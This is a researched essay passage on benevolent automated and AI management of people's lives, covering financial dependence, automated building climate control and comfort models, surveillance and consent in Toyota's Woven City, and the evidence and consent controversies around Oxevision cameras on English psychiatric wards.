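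People who have no income of their own can suffer financially for it decades later. After a divorce past age 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%. Many of these women had given up paid work to raise children, and the gap in their careers remains even if they have a job when the marriage ends. These figures measure money, not happiness, and they partly reflect women's lower pay generally. But they show how an arrangement that suited both partners for thirty years can leave one of them financially vulnerable.

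Citizens of the Gulf states have depended on their governments in a similar way. In 2001 most of these states employed more than 60% of their national workforce in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. The jobs were secure, well paid and fairly light, and public employees in Arab countries report more happiness and life satisfaction than private employees. After oil prices crashed in the 2010s, governments tried to move citizens into private work, but many were poorly prepared for it. When people objected to cuts in subsidies on necessities, the authorities often restricted civic space and increased repression.

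A survey taken before the crash would have found mostly contented people. The government could already change the terms at will. Philosophers who care about non-domination object to such power, but it did people little harm until the government used it. A hedonist can accept this and say that the harm began with the cuts. But a hedonist who wants to know how people will fare in twenty years still has a reason to ask whether they could cope if the provider changed its mind.

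Relying on the state can also do people good. The Civilian Conservation Corps, an American relief programme of the 1930s, employed young men on conservation projects. Participants lived about a year longer and earned 4.6% more over their lifetimes, although their wages did not rise in the short run. A randomised trial of Job Corps, a modern version of the programme, had similar results. These programmes were temporary and the young people in them had signed up, whereas a dependent spouse or a Gulf civil servant may have organised a whole life around the provider.

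### Where the comparison with AI management holds and where it breaks

Care homes resemble full management by AI in that residents depend on the system for essentials, leaving is hard, and the people in charge mean well and often know better. Home automation and care software could most easily take over the parts of life that staff control, such as meals and visitors. If residents suffer from having too little to decide even when staff are kind, they could suffer for the same reason under a benevolent AI.

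Care home staff are human, though, and the experiments depended on human contact. Someone the residents knew gave the speeches in Connecticut, and Schulz's residents enjoyed visits from people. None of these studies compared a human manager with a software one. Residents might mind a machine's decisions less, because there is no one to feel humiliated by, or more, because a nurse who sees that someone is upset can let her stay up late and a machine might not.

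Care homes restrict choice partly because they are short of staff. If two carers have to get thirty people dressed, the residents can't all get up when they please. Software that coordinates the work, perhaps with machines that do some of it, could let residents choose when to get up, so an AI-managed home might give people more control over their day than one managed by humans. But the software would still determine which options residents had, and the experiments tested only choices that the home was willing to offer.

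The comparison is also limited because nursing home residents are old and often ill. Results from them may overstate what a healthy 40-year-old would lose, since a 40-year-old can make decisions in other parts of life. They may also understate it, if the very old have learned to expect little. The retirement studies cover younger and healthier people, but most retirees run their own lives without a manager. Chan and colleagues add that nearly all the evidence comes from modern, largely post-industrial societies, whose attitudes to work may change with large-scale automation.

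Dependence on AI could also be broader than the dependence in these studies. A divorced woman can look for a job or turn to her children, and a Gulf citizen who loses a government post may still own a house. Someone who relied on one AI system for income, housing and care could lose all three at once if its owner changed the terms.

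## Buildings and a town run by automatic systems

An office building with automatic heating, cooling and blinds manages the people inside it in a small way. Software decides how warm a room is and how much sun comes in, often for hundreds of people at once. Its aim is mostly benevolent, since it is meant to keep people comfortable, although it also has to suit whoever pays the energy bill. A building controls far less of anyone's life than a nursing home does, but engineers can measure the conditions in a room and compare them with how its occupants feel. They can then check how well the system's settings match what people want, and what happens when people can overrule it.

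### A formula for comfort

The standard model of thermal comfort is the predicted mean vote (PMV), which the Danish engineer Povl Ole Fanger published around 1970. It estimates the average vote of a group on a seven-point scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). According to the review *Intelligent Building Control Systems for Thermal Comfort and Energy-Efficiency* (2021), the model is based on experiments with 1,300 people in climate chambers, where the experimenter sets the temperature.

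It needs six inputs: air temperature, the temperature of surrounding surfaces, air speed, humidity, clothing and activity. From these it works out the thermal load, L, which is how much more heat the body produces than it would lose if the person were comfortable. The vote is then

PMV = (0.303 × e^(−0.036M) + 0.028) × L

where M is the heat the body produces, in watts per square metre of skin. For someone at a desk M is about 70, so the bracket comes to about 0.052. If her thermal load is 9.5 watts per square metre, the PMV is +0.5, halfway between neutral and slightly warm.

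A second formula turns the vote into the predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD), meaning the share of people who would feel at least warm or at least cool, two or more points from neutral:

PPD = 100 − 95 × e^(−0.03353 × PMV⁴ − 0.2179 × PMV²)

Building standards commonly ask for a predicted mean vote (PMV), a measure of thermal comfort, between −0.5 and +0.5. Up to about 10% of occupants are predicted to be dissatisfied in a building that meets this standard. At a PMV of 1, the figure is 26%.

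Even at a PMV of zero, the formula predicts that 5% of people will be dissatisfied, because people differ in what they find comfortable. By this formula, a system with perfect sensors and no goal except comfort would still leave one person in twenty too hot or too cold unless it could adjust conditions for each person.

### How often the formula is right

The model is much less accurate for individuals. *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* (Cheung, Schiavon, Parkinson and colleagues, 2019) tested it against the ASHRAE Global Thermal Comfort Database II, the largest collection of its kind, which pairs people's votes in real buildings with measurements of the conditions around them. (ASHRAE is the American engineering society that writes the best-known comfort standard.) The model predicted people's votes correctly 34% of the time, compared with about 14% for picking one of the seven points at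 random. But a rule that always answered "neutral" would do about as well wherever a third of the occupants felt neutral, which is a modest share for a comfortable building.

*Evaluation of the accuracy of PMV and its several revised models* repeated the test on 41,977 records from China. The PMV model was right 41.2% of the time in air-conditioned buildings and 31.9% of the time in buildings running without heating or cooling, and its predictions were off by about a point on average. Its accuracy did not exceed 60% for any climate, building type or cooling system.

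Fanger designed the model for groups, so judging it by its predictions for individuals is a little unfair. If ten people in a room feel slightly warm and ten feel slightly cool, the mean vote is zero, and a prediction of zero matches the average but nobody's actual vote. But *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026) notes that engineers also use the model to predict the comfort of a single person, for example in a private office.

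In the terms used earlier, this is harm from error, and engineers have a remedy. A personal comfort model learns from one occupant's own feedback, along with measurements of the room or of the person's body. Wearable sensors can supply skin temperature, heart rate and activity. *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026) reports that recent models of this kind beat the PMV by more than 30–50% in accuracy. Another method needs less data from each newcomer because it predicts their preferences from the data of earlier occupants who seem to have similar tastes, but the 2026 replication found no evidence that this improves predictions.

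If that holds up, a building can learn its occupants' preferences only by observing each person for a while. More observation reduces its mistakes, but some people will dislike being watched more than they dislike the mistakes. With a working thermostat, an occupant can provide the same information when it matters, without having her heart rate monitored.

### Blinds and windows

People often override automatic building systems when they can. In *Monitoring manual control of electric lighting and blinds*, Reinhart and Voss (2003) studied ten German offices with automatic blinds that occupants could also move themselves. The occupants often reversed the system's adjustments, mostly by raising blinds it had just lowered, but they accepted automatic raising much more readily. In *Building automation and perceived control*, Meerbeek and colleagues (2014) spent five months following 40 Dutch offices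 with automatic outside blinds. Most occupants turned the automatic mode off permanently.

Much of the overriding in the German offices was probably a disagreement about the result. If people had simply resented a machine moving their blinds, they should have minded it raising them as well as lowering them, but they objected mainly when the system took away their daylight and view. Lowering blinds on a sunny day also keeps heat out and saves on cooling, which the building's owner may want more than the person at the desk does. Reactance may have added to the overriding, since losing a view is also losing an option, and the two can't be separated using these records.

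Windows are a better test. Brager, Paliaga and de Dear (2004), in *Operable windows, personal control and occupant comfort*, studied a naturally ventilated office building in California. They collected more than 1,000 survey responses in a warm season and as many in a cool one. Some workers could easily open a window and others couldn't. The two groups responded differently to the same temperatures, even with the same clothing and level of activity. In the warm season, the workers with more control felt neither warm nor cool at a temperature about 1.5°C higher than the others, which was closer to the actual temperature of their workspaces.

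People with a window they can open may tolerate heat better because they use it, which keeps their worst moments short. They probably also expect August to be warm, while someone in a sealed office expects 22°C all year and regards 25°C as a fault in the building. Heat may also be less unpleasant to people who know they could end it.

The people by the windows may also have had better places to work. They get more light, a view and fresher air, and in many offices they are the more senior staff. The researchers matched temperature, clothing and activity, but they could not match seniority or the quality of the workspace. The difference showed up in the temperature at which people felt neutral, which counts somewhat against this explanation. A nice view could easily make someone rate her office more highly, but it is less obvious why it would make 23°C feel cooler.

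*Experimental study of the influence of anticipated control on human thermal sensation and thermal comfort* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2014) kept conditions in a climate chamber the same and varied only whether participants expected to be able to control them, so a better room could not explain any difference. In neutral to warm conditions, people felt cooler, by 0.4 to 0.5 points on the thermal scale, and more comfortable when they expected to have control.

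Half a point is a large difference. Fanger's formula predicts that 26% of people will be dissatisfied in a room at +1, but only 10% in a room at +0.5. The formula leaves out the effect of control, because none of its six inputs records who controls the thermostat. The laboratory games measured how much people valued deciding when the outcome stayed the same, whereas in the chamber people's sense of control changed how the same outcome felt. Even a strict hedonist therefore has a reason to care about who is in control.

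The chamber experiment varied perceived control, not agency, so a dummy thermostat dial might bring much of the same benefit. If employees found out, they would have good reason to distrust the building's other controls. The experiment was also short, and the participants were not there day after day. Someone who has a working thermostat but never uses it might stop noticing that she has it.

### Heating and cooling run by AI

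Trials of AI-run heating and cooling have produced much better evidence about energy than about people. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning for residential and commercial HVAC* (Khabbazi et al., 2025) reviews 104 papers on trials in real buildings. The software either planned ahead using a model of the building or learned from the results of its own actions. Khabbazi and colleagues judged that 71% of the trials had designs that could make their estimates unreliable. In the other trials, the software cut costs by an average of 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings.

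Those savings are worth having, but they don't measure whether the occupants were content. Time spent inside a target temperature range is a poor substitute for asking them, because Fanger's model often mispredicts individuals' comfort. The strictest comfort class, with a PMV between −0.2 and +0.2, seems too narrow for occupants to distinguish from looser ones, and errors in estimating clothing and activity can be as large as that whole range. A controller could therefore hold a room within it without anyone noticing a benefit.

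A trial could count overrides instead, since people who are uncomfortable will use the controls. This is a better measure, and the software can learn from it. But the count falls when the system improves, and also when people give up on it or someone removes the override button. The Dutch workers who switched off their automatic blinds would have stopped adding to the count.

In late August 2022 the energy company Xcel locked about 22,000 customers in Colorado out of their smart thermostats for several hours on a hot day because the grid was short of power. The customers had joined a scheme that credited their bills for letting the company adjust their air conditioning. Customers told the Denver television station KMGH that they had been able to override such adjustments before, and some reported temperatures of up to 88°F (31°C) at home.

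This was a remote command that needed no AI, and it was not a benevolent system in the strict sense, because Xcel was trying to protect the grid rather than each household's comfort. The customers had agreed to the scheme, but many probably knew it only as one in which they could always say no. A promise of an override matters most on days when the operator would rather not honour it. Trials that last a few mild weeks will seldom include such days, so their satisfaction scores will seldom reflect them.

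### Woven City

Toyota is trying automatic systems on a whole neighbourhood, Woven City, on the site of a former car factory near Mount Fuji. Woven by Toyota, the subsidiary that runs the project, announced the opening in *Toyota Woven City Officially Launches as a Test Course* (2025). The city opened that September, when the first residents moved in. The company calls residents "Weavers" and the firms that test products on them "Inventors".

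The town had about 100 residents in April 2026. By its first anniversary it had about 160 in some 80 households, according to Mynavi News' *トヨタの実証都市「Woven City」、始動から1年で約30件の実証が進行* (2026), a Japanese report on the company's announcement. The first phase should eventually house about 300 people and the finished town about 2,000.

The main purpose of the technology is road safety, with the goal of no traffic accidents at all. Toyota UK's *New technologies developed, tested and refined at Woven City* (2026) and Woven by Toyota (2026) describe a set of connected systems, some of them still at an early stage:

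| System | What it takes in | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AI Vision Engine | Footage from cameras, data from vehicles and input from users | Interprets what is happening, looks for patterns and detects risks |
| Behavior AI | Patterns in how people act | Predicts what they will do |
| Integrated ANZEN System | Camera data from vehicles and traffic signals | Informs drivers and pedestrians, and can adjust signals and co-ordinate vehicles |
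| Infra Hub | Data on people, vehicles and infrastructure | Lets vehicles, robots and buildings work together |
| Data Fabric | Residents' choices about their data | Controls who receives which personal data, and for what purpose |

Woven City is mostly an AI-supervised environment. Keeping a traffic light red while a pedestrian is still crossing is a decision about people, but hardly anyone would want to make it personally. Residents still run their own working and family lives. The town is therefore a weak example of full management by AI, weaker than the barista's café. It is more useful as an example of being watched at home and in the street.

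*What It Was Like Inside Toyota's Futuristic City*, an article on the car website The Autopian, describes "a lot of cameras, everywhere". Toyota paid for the journalist's visit in April 2026. The back part of a coffee shop run by the Japanese company UCC has cameras in the ceiling. The system records which drink a customer has bought and analyses what they do next, including whether they seem tired, how hard they seem to be concentrating and how long they stay. UCC wants to know how coffee affects concentration, and by September it had analysed data on more than 300 participants. Nobody in the coffee shop gets better or worse service as a result, so any harm would have to come from being watched.

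The monitoring will probably become more detailed. Woven by Toyota plans to release a new version of the vision system before the end of 2026 that can infer why an event happened and pick out particular behaviour by people and vehicles. The air-conditioning company Daikin is developing a room that combines air conditioning with images, sound and scent. Given what happened with the blinds, whether the person in that room can turn the system off will matter a good deal.

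### What residents agree to

Toyota's rules for people applying in August 2026 require everyone in a household to agree, before moving in, to share "necessary residency data" and to let the company use their image, which may appear on television or social media. A parent or guardian consents for children under 16, while those aged 16 and 17 must also agree themselves. The lease runs from March 2027 to February 2029, and applicants can see the actual home only after signing the lease.

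Under its privacy notice, Toyota can use personal data to run services, do research and develop products. It can also share data with other businesses, for example when those businesses carry out surveys or a resident uses their products. Residents can ask Toyota to correct, delete or stop using their data, and the company promises to respond as the law requires.

This is better consent than most people give to the cameras on their own high street, which they never agreed to. But it comes as a package, so somebody who likes the flat and the robots but not the cameras can only stay away. The Data Fabric is meant to offer finer control. Woven by Toyota's *KAKEZAN 2026*, an account of a technology showcase, describes a framework in which people grant or refuse access to their data in real time, depending on who is asking, what they want and why. The two arrangements are compatible if the residency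 data are a fixed minimum and residents control the rest, which seems the most likely reading. How much freedom that leaves residents depends on how large the minimum is.

Children are the hardest case, because they live with a decision their parents made. The Autopian accepts that the adults gave informed consent but notes that the children may not have.

Residents also have few ways to change the rules. Auto.cz's Czech article *V tomto městě by chtěl žít každý* ("Everyone would want to live in this city") notes that the town has no ordinary local government or elections of its own. Residents must register in the surrounding city of Susono, so those who are citizens can presumably vote there, but Toyota decides what to test in Woven City. When the Autopian visited, residents had covered a prototype vending machine, which gave no sign of what it sold, with notes that were apparently not all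 complimentary. Designers like that sort of feedback, but it doesn't give residents a vote on decisions such as whether to have cameras above the coffee tables.

### No welfare figures after a year

Toyota's stated aim is to "enhance well-being for all", yet it has apparently published no measurements of its residents' wellbeing. The anniversary figures that Mynavi News reported are about activity, including about 30 trials with residents, more than 1,000 tasks carried out by household robots in 11 homes, and over 1,000 applications in the 2025 recruitment round. The number of applications shows that people expect to like the town, but not whether residents like it after a year.

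Auto.cz reports that Woven City residents enjoy the quiet and the reliable transport but still feel some unease at living in an experiment. That fits the idea that being watched can bother people even when everything works. The evidence is weak, because the article draws on other publications and acknowledges that Toyota restricts media access and that detailed accounts from residents are scarce. *Who Will Live in Woven City and What Will They Do?* (2026), on the company's news site Toyota Times, introduces Yuta Tomikawa, a reporter who moved in that January, and says he will cover both the benefits and the challenges. He may well do so, but Toyota both built the town and publishes his reports.

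Even a good survey of the residents would be hard to interpret. The first residents were employees of Toyota group companies and their families who had volunteered. They probably like new technology and trust Toyota more than most people do. Like the barista in Stockholm, they have a reason to be polite about their employer, which also provides their homes. John Absmeier, chief technology officer of Woven by Toyota, has acknowledged that the residents are somewhat self-selected enthusiasts and that this may bias their feedback.

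Opening the town to outsiders will help only partly. In August 2026 Toyota sought about 25 more households from the surrounding prefecture, with no requirement to work for the company. But it asks residents to have a "passion" for expanding mobility and to keep a positive attitude when equipment breaks down. Because Toyota selects people for their positive attitude, it can't learn much from how positive residents are.

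Toyota has an unusually good comparison group, since far more people applied than could move in. It could ask successful and unsuccessful applicants the same questions about mood, life satisfaction and sense of control, before the move and for several years afterwards. If it drew some of the places by lot, the two groups would start out similarly enthusiastic, and any later difference would be due to living there. Because Toyota is also the landlord, someone else should probably collect the answers.

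## Cameras that watch over patients in psychiatric wards

Unlike the residents of Woven City, who applied to live among cameras, psychiatric patients in England seldom choose their ward, and those detained under the Mental Health Act 1983 can't leave it. About half of the country's mental health trusts, the public bodies that run these hospitals, have used a camera system called Oxevision to check on patients in their bedrooms. Its maker, LIO, traded as Oxehealth until August 2025 and has since renamed the product (LIO, 2025).

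### What the camera does

*Oxevision camera-sensors and the care in your room*, Oxford Health's leaflet for patients, describes a unit on the bedroom wall with an infrared camera and two infrared lights, so it works in the dark. Software measures pulse and breathing rate from the video. To take a reading, a nurse opens a clear view of the room, which closes after 15 seconds.

The software also sends alerts, for example when a patient has spent a long time in the bathroom or by the door, or when someone else has entered the room. The nurse then sees a blurred view, again for 15 seconds, and decides whether to go there. The camera runs continuously while the system is on. It records no sound, and the system deletes clear footage after 24 hours unless the trust needs it for an investigation.

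Without cameras, nurses must check on every patient in person at least once an hour, day and night, and in many cases every 15 minutes. Dewa and colleagues (2023) note in *A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology for patients* that these checks can cause insomnia, which researchers have linked to agitation, aggression and suicidal behaviour. Cameras are meant to let patients sleep while staff still notice falls and self-harm in time.

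Psychiatric wards need ways to keep patients safe. Between 2009 and 2019, 1,109 psychiatric inpatients in the UK died by suicide, according to *Vision-based patient monitoring systems (VBPMS) in mental health wards* (Odunlade, Pithouse and Hasler, 2022), guidance for a forum of NHS nurse directors.

AI only supervises patients on the ward, which is far from fully managing their lives. But patients are there day and night, and other people control most of what happens to them, so a ward comes closer to full management of daily life than an office or Woven City does.

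The system also has limits that patients might not expect. In its *Vision based patient monitoring system (VBPMS) policy*, RDaSH, the trust for Rotherham, Doncaster and South Humber, tells staff that the software sends no alert if a patient's pulse or breathing becomes abnormal or stops. It can't take accurate readings from someone who is moving. Staff must go to the room if bedding hides the patient's face or body.

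### What the studies found

The Care Quality Commission, which regulates health care in England, paid the consultancy SQW for a rapid review of the evidence. The regulator's *Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* (2025) summarises the results, based on 68 documents and 11 interviews. Most of the evidence on self-harm came from one study, which found 44% fewer incidents in bedrooms on wards with the monitoring system and 48% fewer involving ligatures. One trust reported 26% less use of restraint in four psychiatric intensive care units. SQW cautioned that much of the evidence came from people who already had a particular view of the technology.

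Staff can't use the camera to look into the bathroom, so a count of bedroom incidents could fall because some patients hurt themselves elsewhere. Former patients' accounts in the SQW review suggested that monitoring could increase or alter the risk of self-harm. Some evidence against a shift to the bathroom comes from a 2020 business case in North Staffordshire Combined Healthcare NHS Trust's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2025), which cites a study on five wards that found 66% fewer ligature incidents in bathrooms.

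The economics of the cameras have been studied more closely. Malcolm and colleagues (2022), *Economic evaluation of a vision-based patient monitoring and management system*, uses data from a single trust and compares a year before the cameras arrived with the period after. Oxehealth paid a health economics consultancy in York to build a model and write the paper, and its other two authors had led the clinical study of Oxevision.

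| | Acute adult wards | Dementia wards |
|---|---|---|
| Beds in the study | 42 | 24, with the system in half the bedrooms |
| Period with the cameras | 12 months | 22 months |
| Change in one-to-one observation | 20% less, not statistically significant | 71% less |
| Change in night-time bedroom falls | Not measured | 48% fewer |
| Estimated saving per patient | £272 | £4,591 |

Most of the savings came from cutting one-to-one observation, in which a member of staff stays with a patient. When Malcolm and colleagues left out the uncertain 20% for the acute wards, the saving there disappeared. The dementia result is stronger, and halving night-time falls would matter a great deal to frail people. The model contains no measure of patients' quality of life, so an hour without a nurse counts as money saved whether the patient felt relieved or abandoned.

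Before-and-after comparisons are weak evidence. The Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into deaths among patients of Essex mental health services between 2000 and 2023, asked the Oxford statisticians Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou to assess 45 papers on Oxevision. They told a hearing (Lampard Inquiry, 2026) that staffing or medication may change when the cameras arrive, and that a before-and-after study can't separate the effects. A trust that buys cameras after an unusually bad year would probably have a better next year even without them. Edwards, in *Mental health services in Essex*, quotes their conclusion that the research gives "only limited and cautious support" for the system.

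NHS England had already asked for a systematic review, *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives* (2024), which covers ordinary CCTV as well as Oxevision. One of the Oxevision studies in it surveyed 12 patients and six carers after the system's use in seclusion, where staff isolate a disturbed patient. The National Survivor User Network (NSUN), made up of people who have experienced mental ill health, reports that the review found most of the research to be of low quality. According to NSUN, 28.1% of the studies declared conflicts of interest. NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* quotes the review's conclusion that the evidence does not support using surveillance technologies to improve safety or care, or to cut costs.

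Laura Cozens, LIO's head of patient safety, told the inquiry in October 2026 that the evidence should not be taken as proof that the system is ineffective or unsafe. Her point is correct but limited. Roughly 100 psychiatric inpatients a year died by suicide in the UK over the period the nurse directors cite, so a study of a few wards could not show whether cameras prevent deaths.

Both sides cite counts, but these are weak evidence of whether the cameras make patients safer. LBC's *Use of controversial cameras to monitor mental health patients to be examined* reports that Cozens has cited 1,774 incidents in which the system helped staff respond to a patient who might otherwise have been seriously harmed. UA.News' *Families call for ban on cameras in England's psychiatric wards*, a summary of a Guardian article, reports that five patients at the Essex trust died by suicide or unexpectedly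 over two years while the system was monitoring them. Nobody knows in how many of the 1,774 incidents a nurse on an ordinary round would have reached the patient in time, or how many of the five would have died on a ward without cameras.

North East London's trust installed the cameras in bedrooms on three wards in March 2023, two more that October and eight in the first half of 2024. Choosing the order of the wards at random would have made a better study possible, because the later wards would have been a fair comparison for the earlier ones. Donnelly described a similar design to the inquiry, in which everyone gets the intervention but some get it later.

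### Sleep, safety and fear

Some patients like the system. On an Oxford ward where staff used it for more than 17,000 night-time checks, all the patients surveyed reported a better sense of sleep and safety, and 86% reported better privacy or dignity. The North Staffordshire business case, which cites these figures, omits the number of patients who answered. It also cites preliminary medical data suggesting that sleep was no worse, a more modest claim than the patients' reports of better sleep. Still, the preference makes sense, because a silent camera may be less intrusive than a door that opens every 15 minutes all night.

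But part of the reassurance may depend on a mistake. NSUN argues that patients who feel safer often overestimate what the system can do. A woman might sleep well because she wrongly believes an alarm will sound if she stops breathing. A hedonist would still count her good sleep as a benefit, but staff who let her keep believing in the alarm would risk losing her trust.

Other patients found the camera unbearable. Channel 4 News' *Why cameras in mental health bedrooms are under scrutiny* interviewed "Loretta", an NHS mental health worker who had raised concerns about Oxevision at work and was herself detained about a year later. She says staff used the system after she refused consent. She moved her mattress into the bathroom, the only place the camera did not cover, and slept under a shower that came on every couple of hours. Oxevision is meant to protect patients' sleep, but if her account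 is accurate, it caused her to lose a good deal of sleep.

Sophie Alderman, who was 27, had a deep fear of being spied on. She killed herself in 2022 while a patient at Rochford Hospital in Essex, where staff monitored her with the camera system Oxevision. Her mother told the Lampard Inquiry she believed the system had worsened her daughter's paranoia. It is impossible to tell from one case how much the camera contributed. But fear of being watched is a common symptom of the illnesses these wards treat, and patients in rooms with Oxevision are in fact being monitored by a camera.

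There is little independent research on patients. Dewa and colleagues, who work at Imperial College London and West London NHS Trust and not for the company, interviewed patients and staff in a high-secure hospital, where every patient is detained. People with experience of the hospital helped to design the study. After campaigners criticised it, Dewa, Hafferty and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *A response to "Surveillance is not safety"* that they had reported patients' paranoia and anxiety. A qualitative study like this can show that such reactions occur, but not how common they are.

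The campaign group Stop Oxevision, a network of current and former inpatients, warns that the camera can replicate past abuse for people whose abusers watched or filmed them. Its open letter adds that a nurse usually knocks and the patient knows when someone has looked in, but she doesn't know when staff have looked through the camera. Oxford's leaflet explains that the red glow on the unit comes from the infrared light and does not mean that staff are looking.

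Fewer errors would not remove this harm. Better rules might have saved Elise Sebastian, a 16-year-old who died after staff muted her monitor and failed to check on her adequately. Better software might produce fewer false alarms, but even with both improvements Loretta would presumably have gone to sleep in the shower.

### Consent on a locked ward

Detention and capacity are separate matters in English law. Doctors can detain people whose illness puts them or others at risk. Capacity means being able to make a particular decision, so a detained patient may still be able to decide about a camera. If she can't, staff can decide in her "best interests", a legal form of paternalism.

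At first, most trusts avoided the question of consent. Odunlade and colleagues describe two models. Under implicit consent, the system monitors every patient from admission. Patients may object, but a clinician decides whether to switch it off. Under explicit consent, the system stays off until the patient agrees. In 2022 most trusts with the cameras used some form of the implicit model. The guidance recommended neither, though the group that wrote it included a member from Oxehealth.

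The nurse directors had two reasonable objections to letting patients refuse. Some patients can't predict their own impulses or won't talk about them, and the cameras may help these patients most. Staff might also forget that a room's camera is off when a new patient moves in or the shift changes. A checklist could fix the second problem. The first is harder, because the patient at greatest risk may be the one who refuses. But she may also be the one the camera frightens most, as it apparently frightened Alderman.

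An opt-out can mean very little in these conditions. Stop Oxevision quotes an earlier RDaSH policy under which staff had to record a patient's objection, but the objection was "NOT to be actioned at this stage". Even where the rules are better, the staff who ask a patient for consent also influence when she can go outside, what medication she takes and when she goes home. She may worry that refusing will look like a symptom, and she can't go to another hospital instead. When North East London's trust reviewed its use of the system in 2025, it found little evidence that patients' consent had been fully informed, voluntary and free from coercion.

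Consent may cover few decisions, as North Staffordshire's figures show. Between November 2024 and February 2025, the trust recorded 66 admissions to its two pilot wards, an intensive care unit and a ward for older people.

| Ward | Admissions | Agreed | Refused | Lacked capacity | Not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric intensive care | 39 | 22 | 1 | 16 | 0 |
| Older people | 27 | 2 | 0 | 24 | 1 |

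Of the 25 patients who had capacity and gave an answer, 24 agreed. Nearly all of them may have been happy with the camera, or few may have felt able to refuse. Other people decided for the 40 who lacked capacity, and the trust admitted that its records of those discussions were hard to retrieve. Even a perfect consent form would have made no difference to most of the patients, because they lacked the capacity to consent.

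In the most extreme case, the South London and Maudsley trust ran a ward for a single woman from 2019 to 2022, with Oxevision in every area. Staff kept her apart from other patients. They decided to use the cameras in her best interests and did not seek her consent. The trust says it identified no problems with the system, but her own view would be better evidence of how she fared.

### What the campaigners, the charities and the company want

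Stop Oxevision's demands have hardened. In the open letter, which NSUN supported, the group asked NHS England and the trusts to halt the rollout during an independent review of its legality and risks. The group accepted that, with informed consent, a camera might sometimes be less restrictive than constant observation by staff. Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026) reports that the group's lawyers later asked the Essex trust to stop using the system in all inpatient bedrooms within three months.

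NSUN objects mainly to the quality of the research and the risk that cameras will be used in place of missing staff. The charity Rethink Mental Illness has taken a middle position. Its *Our position on Oxevision, the new monitoring system in mental health units* (2023) acknowledged that some people might prefer a camera to being woken, but called for regular, specific consent from fully informed patients. In February 2025 the charity asked for a pause until trusts could show that they were following NHS England's new rules.

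The company replies that it supports explicit consent and never meant the system to replace nurses. Cozens has also said that the system "may not be suitable for everyone". When Channel 4 News asked whether LIO checked that hospitals were obtaining consent, she said the company makes the technology and does not tell organisations how to use it. Clinicians are better placed to judge a patient's needs, but the company knows how dozens of wards use its product, while a hospital knows mostly about its own.

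Many of the trusts stress the burden of the old checks and say the cameras add protection between checks. Critics say staff come to rely on the cameras. Peter Mant, a lawyer for more than 70 bereaved families, told the Lampard Inquiry that remote monitoring had too often replaced direct observation, so that patients missed contact with staff. The economic evaluation partly supports this concern, since most of the savings came from staff spending less time with patients.

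### The rules and what trusts changed

In February 2025, NHS England published eight principles for using digital technology on mental health wards. Staff must always seek consent from a patient who has capacity. If the patient lacks capacity, staff need consent from someone with legal authority to give it, or a documented best-interests decision. They must never apply a technology to a whole ward as a "blanket approach". Trusts should not use technology to make up for low staffing. They must assess the evidence before buying it and measure its effect on patients afterwards.

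Odunlade and colleagues had earlier advised against using the cameras in only some rooms on a ward, because staff would have to follow two sets of procedures. But under the NHS England principles, wards normally end up with this arrangement.

The regulator's advice is less demanding for detained patients. The Care Quality Commission's *Brief guide*, from August 2025, tells inspectors to check that staff are trained, that each patient has an individual plan or risk assessment, and that hospitals do not use the system covertly or to cut staff. It refers to consent or a best-interests assessment for other patients, but for people under the Mental Health Act it asks providers to consider "patients' views", so a hospital could consider a detained patient's views and still leave the camera on.

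Complaints and the inquiry probably did as much as the guidance to change practice. In March 2026 the health service ombudsman ordered the Essex trust to compensate a patient known as Miss B for failings in its use of Oxevision. The trust then considered pausing the system but made it opt-in instead. Novara Media's *'Creepy' Bedroom Surveillance Tech a 'Clear Legal Risk' for NHS Trusts* (2026) reports that the data protection regulator had begun investigating the company. It also quotes the objection that consent is "not a cure-all", because patients can't meaningfully agree to something with no clear clinical justification.

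The Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026) describes practice at four trusts outside Essex. The position in 2026 at those four trusts, plus Essex and RDaSH, was as follows.

| Trust | Where it uses the system | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Essex Partnership | Inpatient wards | Off unless the patient gives informed consent |
| Oxford Health | 25 of 26 wards | Off until the patient agrees; staff can override if the patient lacks capacity |
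| RDaSH | Inpatient wards | A refusal stands if the patient has capacity; staff must switch the system on in seclusion |
| North East London | Seclusion and emergency assessment rooms, after removal from most wards | On by default |
| East London | Seclusion only, on 13 wards | Patients can object; clinicians decide |
| South London and Maudsley | Nowhere | The rooms that had the system closed or changed use |

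Oxford Health offers the clearest choice. According to its leaflet, patients can have the camera or have staff check on them only in person, and they can change their minds at any time without affecting their care. The leaflet also nudges patients towards the camera by calling the system "an important part of the care", and they cannot refuse both kinds of monitoring. Still, a patient who dreads cameras and one who dreads footsteps at night can each choose the arrangement that suits them. Self-determination theory predicts that both would do better than patients who had the same arrangement imposed on them, and Oxford's wards would be a good place to test this.

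Under the RDaSH policy, staff can override a patient's refusal only if they have concerns about the patient's capacity, but in practice the refusal itself may prompt those concerns. A patient who agrees without understanding much is less likely to have her capacity questioned. A patient who withdraws consent also can't have existing recordings deleted, because they stay in her clinical record.

The seclusion room is the main exception to the move towards consent. East London's trust argues that people there are often too distressed to discuss cameras, and that asking could delay monitoring and upset them further. That may well be true in the first hour, but it is a weaker reason for leaving the system on once the patient is calm enough to be asked.

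Kate Lampard, who chairs the inquiry, said in October 2026 that she would make interim recommendations if she found an urgent risk to patients, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks*. LIO planned to start introducing its new platform in the UK in 2026. The platform will schedule nurses' checks, send alerts when they miss one and report on how well they comply. That could help a patient like Elise Sebastian, whom staff did not check on properly, and it would also put the nurses under the software's supervision.

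## Warehouses and delivery platforms managed by algorithms

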